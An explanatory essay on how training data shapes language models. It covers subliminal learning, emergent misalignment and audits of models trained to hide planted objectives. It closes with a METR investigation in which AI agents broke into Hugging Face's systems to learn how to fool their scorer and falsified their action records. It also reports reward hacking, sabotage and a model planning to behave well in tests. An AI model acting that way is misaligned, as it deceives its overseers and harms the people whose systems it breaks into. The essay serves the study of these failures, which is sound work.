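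Gradient descent can produce more order even on Picbreeder images. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised most of its weights and retrained it, after which many of its hidden units became symmetric. They also trained a dense network and repeatedly removed near-duplicate units, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343 and revealed more regular features. Removing the same number of weights in other ways did not have this effect, and the method worked best at a particular depth for each picture.

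To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Their score was the share of weights that passed. This is less subjective than judging sweeps by eye, but a weight that hardly affects the picture would pass as easily as one that opens the mouth.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first network for making that activity easy to reconstruct as well as for drawing the right picture. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular hidden units than one trained only on the picture, although the two networks' outputs were nearly identical. With the same addition, a transformer learning division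 modulo 97 typically reached 99% accuracy on new pairs in about a twelfth of the steps. The slower transformer, however, had also developed regular internal patterns by the time it learned the task.

### The argument from natural selection

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, uses biological evolution to illustrate how training for one objective could produce a system that pursues another. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, and it produced people, who plan and pursue goals that mostly don't concern genes. People want food, sex, company and status because pursuing these tended to lead to more descendants in the environments where their ancestors lived.

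Under modern conditions, acting on these motives often does not increase reproductive fitness. With birth control, people can satisfy a desire for sex without having children, and few men donate sperm as often as they can. A network might similarly acquire goals that merely correlated with a high score in training. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

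Human motives show that such a mismatch can happen, but not how likely it is in a neural network. Critics such as Quintin Pope object that natural selection and gradient descent act on different things. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe selection as optimising a brain's initial state, including its reflexes and its potential for learning, after which the brain learns during life. Children don't inherit what their parents' brains have learned. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour, and keeps those changes. In this respect natural selection is more like Chalmers's experiment, where selection shaped a learning rule and every network started afresh, than like training a language model.

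Natural selection also provides much coarser feedback. It acts on how many descendants an organism leaves over its whole life, whereas gradient descent calculates a correction to every weight from each batch of examples. These corrections can remove a goal that lowers reward during training, but not a goal that never lowers it during training, as in CoinRun.

Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them want fitness itself. But a language model can learn from its training text what its developers want. This removes one obstacle to training it to want the same thing, though a model that can describe an objective may not pursue it.

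Finally, developers can test a network in new conditions and change its training if it does the wrong thing, whereas nobody was checking how human motives affected fitness. Varying the coin's position during training helped in CoinRun, but the developers first had to think of moving it.

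## Fine-tuned traits that the training data do not show

Developers often fine-tune an existing language model, meaning they train it further on a small dataset. A person can read such a dataset, or at least a good sample of it. Two discoveries from 2025 show that the model can still learn something very different from what a careful reader would expect.

### A preference passed on through numbers

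Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported the first of these traits in *Subliminal Learning*. In a system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, they told a language model that it loved owls. They then had this model, the teacher, continue lists of random numbers. The researchers kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although it was never given the system prompt.

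*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download, with actors and politicians as well as animals. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered lists. A control student trained on lists from the same model without the system prompt. One student of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control.

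The controls matter because fine-tuning can change a model's preferences even when the teacher has none. In that case, according to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of naming an animal rises for some animals and falls for others, and it changes most for those the model already named often.

Reading the lists would not have revealed much about the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues compared numbers from a panda-loving teacher with those from the control, and the most common numbers were the same in both, mostly runs of consecutive digits such as 123 and 678. They also trained a probe to tell the two kinds of list apart. Given one of each, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A statistician with thousands of lists of each kind might well detect that small difference, but nothing about it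 indicates a preference for pandas.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the signal comes from how often the teacher uses each number. They replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the teacher's frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. In small models from the Pythia family, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo models they acquired only 5% to 36%, and in earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Someone could therefore find a good part of the signal in Pythia by counting numbers, but they would also need to know which animal that particular model associates with those numbers.

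The effect varies with the model, the trait and the data. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in the model Ministral 8B. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named the preferred animal less often than the control did. Single-digit lists carried more of the preference than three-digit ones, although the researchers had expected them to carry less.

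### Why imitation carries the preference along

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for a simplified case. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which each output on the student's training inputs changes with each weight. For a small $\Delta$, the teacher's outputs on those inputs change by about $J\Delta$.

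The student now takes one step of gradient descent to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of this error at the starting weights is $-J^\top J\Delta$, so with step size $\eta$ the student moves by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The product of this movement with the teacher's is

$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about. It moves partly in that direction if the teacher's outputs on those inputs have changed at all.

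To get from weights to a preference, suppose also that the teacher acquired its preference in a single small gradient step on some loss $\mathcal{L}$, so that $\Delta = -\varepsilon\nabla\mathcal{L}$. The student's step then changes $\mathcal{L}$ by about $-(\eta/\varepsilon)\|J\Delta\|^2$, which is never positive, so imitating the numbers also moves the student towards the preference.

A model with two weights, both starting at 0, shows how this works. Its score for a certain number is $w_1 + w_2$ and its score for "owl" is $w_1$. Training the teacher raises $w_1$ to 1, so both of its scores are 1. Training the student to match only the teacher's number score, with a step size of 0.5, raises both of the student's weights to 0.5. Its number score now matches the teacher's, and its owl score has risen to 0.5, although its training did not involve owls. A student with the same number score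 but an owl score of $w_2 - w_1$ would take the same step, and its owl score would stay at 0.

The argument assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, that the weights change little enough for $J$ to stay roughly constant, and that the student takes a single plain gradient step on the teacher's outputs themselves. Language model students take many steps and are trained only on sampled numbers. In the basic experiment, the teacher's weights don't change at all, since its preference comes from a prompt. The result also does not predict how strong the effect will be. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for networks with two sets of outputs, and notes that the neat form of the proof no longer holds over many steps as the weights drift.

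In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a small teacher network and a student network over many steps. Each network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only its three extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

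On 78% of training steps, the update that best imitated the teacher also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this shared component whenever it was positive, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10%. The student still learned to match the three extra outputs, and its training curve looked the same as before. Two students can therefore fit the same training data about equally well even when only one of them can recognize digits.

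Even when teacher and student share a starting point, $J\Delta$ may contain little of the change that produces a trait. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks to recognise both digits and clothes, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students imitated only the teacher's answers about digits. Zhang and Chen used $J$ and the teacher's movement to estimate what share of the change behind the confusion was visible in those answers.

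| Model | Estimated visible share | Student's confusion rate, relative to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional networks | About 0 | About 0 |
| Narrow fully connected network | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Simulated quantum circuit | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The estimate ranks the models correctly but understates the transfer in two of the three rows. It also requires both sets of the teacher's weights, which someone with only the training data would not have.

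### How much the starting model matters

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference that the teacher's system prompt makes to its internal activity, which gave a single vector. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer of the preference to the student. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector, and undoing the change along it removed more than half of the new preference.

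The vector also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Blank and colleagues added each of 16 animals' vectors to the starting model and measured how often it named the animal. These frequencies had a rank correlation of 0.75 with what students later learned. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector had no effect, and students didn't acquire the preference either. This prediction used the starting model and the teacher's prompt, but not the numbers.

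Blank and colleagues thought that transfer between models fails because the models' internal vectors differ. Tang and colleagues then found that it sometimes works. The table gives their results for Pythia models. The middle column is the share of students that were more likely to name the animal than any control student was, and the last column is the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

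| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

They also found transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. This doesn't contradict the derivation, because a shared starting point can be enough for transfer without being necessary. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

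Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect in a Pythia model without LoRA, so it is not always a LoRA artifact.

Nief and colleagues' other main result is more troubling for anyone who tests a model from outside. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With the same prompt, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with a prompt that identified it as Qwen. The original model's figure was 8.9%, so an observer who tested the student without the ChatGPT prompt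 could easily conclude that the fine-tuning had no effect, or even that it made the model less likely to name the wolf.

The student's trait may also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher with a favourite colour often came to prefer related colours, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's favourite. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students' internal representations of images moved towards the teacher's trait after training on only numbers, while those of control students hardly moved.

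A student model can pick up a teacher's traits even when the teacher writes none of the training text. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and adjust their word probabilities towards the teacher's, and the students still picked up the teacher's preferences. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student picked up a judge model's traits even though it received only one score for each answer it wrote.

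### Insecure code

The other discovery of 2025 involved data that people can read. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. It gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and about 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

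Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the change, which seems to depend on what they imply about an assistant that slips them in unasked.

Most of the open models tested did not clearly show this effect, though it might seem predictable in hindsight, since someone who secretly hands over dangerous code probably doesn't wish the user well. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, each with two random seeds. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10. Only two of the 12 were clearly worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code with both seeds.

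The largest effect was in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its average rating was 3.1 points lower with one seed and 4.4 lower with the other. Given an opening about being betrayed by someone trusted, the model wrote that it would end the friendship when it had been fine-tuned on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun when it had been fine-tuned on insecure code. Larger models tended to be more susceptible, but size can't fully explain the effect, because the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 without chat training showed a significant effect with only one of its two seeds.

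In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before its other answers got significantly worse. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after eight of 40 steps. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that overtraining causes the problem and that developers can avoid it by stopping early. But "overtraining" here means finishing a single pass through 5,400 examples, which is not an unusual amount. The advice is useful, but a developer couldn't tell when to stop just from reading the examples.

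### The character behind the answers

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn a narrow habit of writing flawed programs, or it could take on the sort of character that would write them. Both fit the examples, so which one it learns depends on its inductive bias and on what it had already learned.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found evidence of such a character inside GPT-4o. They broke the model's activity down into features and looked for those that could push the original model towards misaligned answers. The most effective, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts that try to make a model abandon its usual role as an assistant.

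If this feature accounts for much of the change, the content of that change came mainly from the pretraining text, and fine-tuning on the insecure code made the model use the feature more. Anyone searching the code for violent or hostile statements would then be searching the wrong dataset. The intervention shows that the feature can cause misaligned answers, but other features could also contribute.

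Reinforcement learning can also give a model traits that its training data do not show. A model reward hacks when it earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is measured, for instance by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected results without solving the problem. OpenAI researchers reported that when a version of their o3-mini model learned to reward hack, it also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight.

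In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage code for safety research. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Saying that the insecure code was for a security class had much the same effect. In both cases, the behaviour stayed the same but no longer implied bad intentions.

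This remedy may hide some of the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which using such prompts during fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

### Predicting what a dataset will do

The simplest way to predict a dataset's effects is to read it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives a language model only the dataset and asks it to predict specific behaviours after fine-tuning, including on unrelated prompts, and to tie each one to a concrete feature of the data. This might work for insecure code, but filtered numbers have no visible feature that could support a prediction that the model will prefer owls.

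Other methods run the data through the model before training the model on it. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) calculates a direction in a model's activity for each of several traits, such as malice or flattery, from the difference between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. It then scores a dataset by how much further the dataset's answers lie along that direction than the model's own answers to the same prompts. The same dataset can therefore get different scores for different models.

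How far fine-tuning actually moved models along these directions correlated strongly with how much the models then showed the trait (0.76 to 0.97). But movement along the direction for a different trait also correlated with it (0.34 to 0.86). A large shift may therefore be a sign of general misbehaviour and be of little use for predicting which kind.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that takes the model before fine-tuning, summarises the whole dataset as one vector per layer, adds these vectors to the model's activity while it answers test questions, and measures how likely the unwanted behaviour becomes. The method doesn't need a direction for each trait, but someone still has to choose the questions. A single vector per layer also can't record how the examples differ from one another, so two groups of examples with opposite effects might cancel out.

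It may be easier to predict where misalignment will show up than whether it will occur. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer to each question would be afterwards.

Developers can also check for unwanted traits during or after training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks how a model's activity drifts along seven trait directions. Most of the drift followed one common axis, and the size of the drift was the more consistent sign of emergent misalignment across architectures in LoRA fine-tuning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight new tasks and describes a way to find the direction in the weight changes that is responsible, without knowing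 the trait. Removing that direction weakened the trait and preserved performance on the task.

To trace an effect back to particular examples, researchers use influence functions. The basic idea is that one small gradient step on a training example $z$ changes the loss on a test question $q$ by about

$-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(q)^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$

Influence functions refine this by accounting for the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. Both gradients depend on the weights, so the same example can help one model with a question and have no effect on another. The estimates hold only for small changes, and each example's effect can be tiny. A signal as weak as the one in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment would be easy to miss in any single example.

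Susceptibilities come closest to predicting internal structure from data. A susceptibility is an estimate of how much one part of a model, such as an attention head, would respond if the training data contained slightly more of some kind of text. *Structural Inference* (2025) applies susceptibilities to small language models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) starts from patterns in the text, which anyone could in principle calculate without a model. If two words follow their contexts because of the same patterns, the theory predicts that the model's parts will have similar susceptibilities to both.

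This prediction covers which pieces of text a model should treat alike, but not what computation it performs on them. The underlying mathematics also has a gap, which *You Are What You Eat* (2025) acknowledges. Most of the mathematical results describe Bayesian inference, in which the data determine how probable each setting of the weights is, but gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights.

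## Audits of models with a planted objective

A developer worried about a model often doesn't know which trait to look for, so AI companies carry out alignment audits, which are open-ended searches for unwanted goals and habits. Researchers can test these audits by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors who haven't been told the objective to find it. Because the researchers know the objective, they can compare how much the training data, the outputs and the internals each help.

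### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model a reward-hacking objective, partly by training it on documents that described the behaviour. The model then wrote in ways that a flawed reward would favour. For example, it used a non-standard naming style in Python, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective when asked about it directly.

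Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, three of them with access to its weights and a sample of its training data. Three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed against a model trained to hide something, but it is a poor measure of what each kind of access contributes, because auditors differ in skill and no team can repeat the audit with different access once it knows the answer.

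AI agents can play the auditing game any number of times, since each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could talk to the model, search the model's training data by meaning and use tools that read its internal activity. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both rates may be higher than they would be in a new game, because Anthropic had used this one to develop the agent.

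The data search and the internal tools were both key to winning. In one example, an agent used internal tools to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with a further check. But the agent could use both kinds of tool, so its wins don't show how well it would have done with the internal tools and no data.

Searching the data is also unusually effective in this game, because some of the training documents describe the behaviour. If the model had learned its objective from lists of numbers, as in subliminal learning, a search by meaning would have found nothing. An auditor would then need one of the methods that use the model to trace a trait to the data that produced it.

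### Fifty-six models to audit

Testing on one planted objective can't show which auditing tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers made 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. Two of the four learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them again to stop, using two methods. The first trained them on answers with the confessions removed. The second also penalised confessions, and it hid the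 behaviours better.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most tests it had one other tool. None of the tools searched the training data, so the benchmark only compares evidence from outputs with evidence from internals. The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The table gives some results, averaged over all the audited models.

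| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many prompts in which the model continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that fix the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests models for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

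The three best tools use only outputs, but they require more control over the format than an ordinary chat window allows. They worked because a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent used the same three techniques without those prompts, it succeeded in about 35% of runs, no more often than with chat alone.

Five tools used the models' internals. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference with models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, agents with internal tools did slightly worse than agents with chat alone.

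### Where questioning gets its answers

In one set of runs, the model had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. It found it in eight runs with an internal tool that picked out features concerning regulation and criticism of governments, and in 14 with an activation oracle, another internal tool, which describes a model's activity in words. But two of the prompting tools raised the number to 15.

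No internal tool helped the agent audit the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for a model trained on documents and in 14 for one trained on conversations.

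These prompts got the model to reproduce something like its training data. Plain-text prompts had the same effect on models trained on documents, and the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs with those models. Much of the success from outputs may therefore have come from training data that the outputs revealed. Such prompts might be much less useful for finding a trait that the training data never mention.

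The internals may have contained the information even though the internal tools gave weak results. For example, one model cheated on the tests for impossible programming problems. The tool for finding features showed activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have followed up the clue. The comparison also somewhat favours the prompting tools, because with those tools a second model did much of the agent's work.

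Auditors cannot always detect a planted objective from a model's outputs alone. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on behaviours that nobody had planted in the models. An automated system searched the models' answers for unexpected behaviour. It then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and reran the model to see which edits changed the behaviour. In one case, a model made a coding error because a function's parameters had misleading names.

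Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI agent the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, each of which had helped in earlier games with planted traits. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone, for either of the two models studied or any of the three model families making the predictions.

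The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never a causal link between them. Like probes, these tools only read the model's activity, so the result isn't evidence against interventions.

Karvonen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting their result. Most of the behaviours were simple, and anyone who could run the model could find the answer by trying the edit. In real audits, researchers use these tools on harder questions, such as whether a model knew it was hiding something. The researchers still think the tools are useful, but they treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

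### Whether planted traits are easier to find

Planted traits are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, while a trait that develops during ordinary training could be spread more widely. Half of their models were also trained on descriptions of their own behaviour.

But planted traits could also be harder to find than natural ones. The researchers trained their models not to confess, while natural traits are hidden this way only if ordinary training happens to reward hiding them. Some natural traits might be obvious to anyone who chats with the model for long enough, as flattery was in AuditBench.

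The benchmark results don't establish which effect is larger, but they do show how much an audit's success depends on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group natural traits resemble more, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. A success rate from one kind of planted model therefore doesn't estimate how often an audit would find a natural trait.

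The same uncertainty affects audits that companies run before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent ran thousands of test conversations, and a human auditor used the results to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

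The task was easier than a normal audit because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, but harder because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The automated agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The human found clear evidence against the other two, which the averages had obscured, by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

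One model with a planted sabotage objective generated reasoning that a request might be a test and that behaving well might give it more freedom for sabotage later. If a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### Motives in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Nobody had planted an objective this time, so investigators trying to explain the break-in had no known answer to check against. OpenAI gave access to two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.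 The transcripts include the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes while it works out what to do.

OpenAI had given the agents computer security tasks. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They targeted private datasets that might contain solutions, so an observer might conclude that they wanted to steal the answers.

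The transcripts suggest a different main motive. The agents hoped to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for not solving the task in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Someone who knew the real scoring rules and saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why they didn't submit them.

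METR had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals, and label the reason or reasons each agent gave.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
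| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the models had to choose one main reason for each agent, they classified about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or records. METR notes that these reasons were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might look for records of other attempts to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help and were just looking for something useful.

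Some of the agents' actions support the account in the transcripts. Several agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, which would make little sense if each wanted only its own answer. The transcripts also suggest that the agents did not think the attack was allowed. Many wrote that it was outside the task, and a few held back for ethical reasons. One that continued explained its decision as "task impossible, peers doing it".

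A chain of thought is better evidence of motive than the explanation that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for its sums, because the model writes it before acting and can use it to choose what to do. It may still leave out things that influenced the choice. We also have less reason to suspect that these agents tailored their reasoning to the scorer. They put a lot of effort into falsifying the record of their actions but didn't try to alter their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

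METR cautions that its investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read, so they relied on AI models for most of the analysis and didn't have time to check the labels in the table carefully. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' motives look better than they were. METR found no case in which the model lied, but couldn't rule it out.

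Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained actions the agent had falsified. All the falsified actions METR found were small and obvious tests, though more skilful falsifications would have been harder to notice.

METR also couldn't run the model behind the other 95% or so of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. A direct test of the main motive would be to give that model the same tasks, tell it truthfully that no scorer reads the transcripts, and see whether it submits the answers it has or still joins an attack. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.
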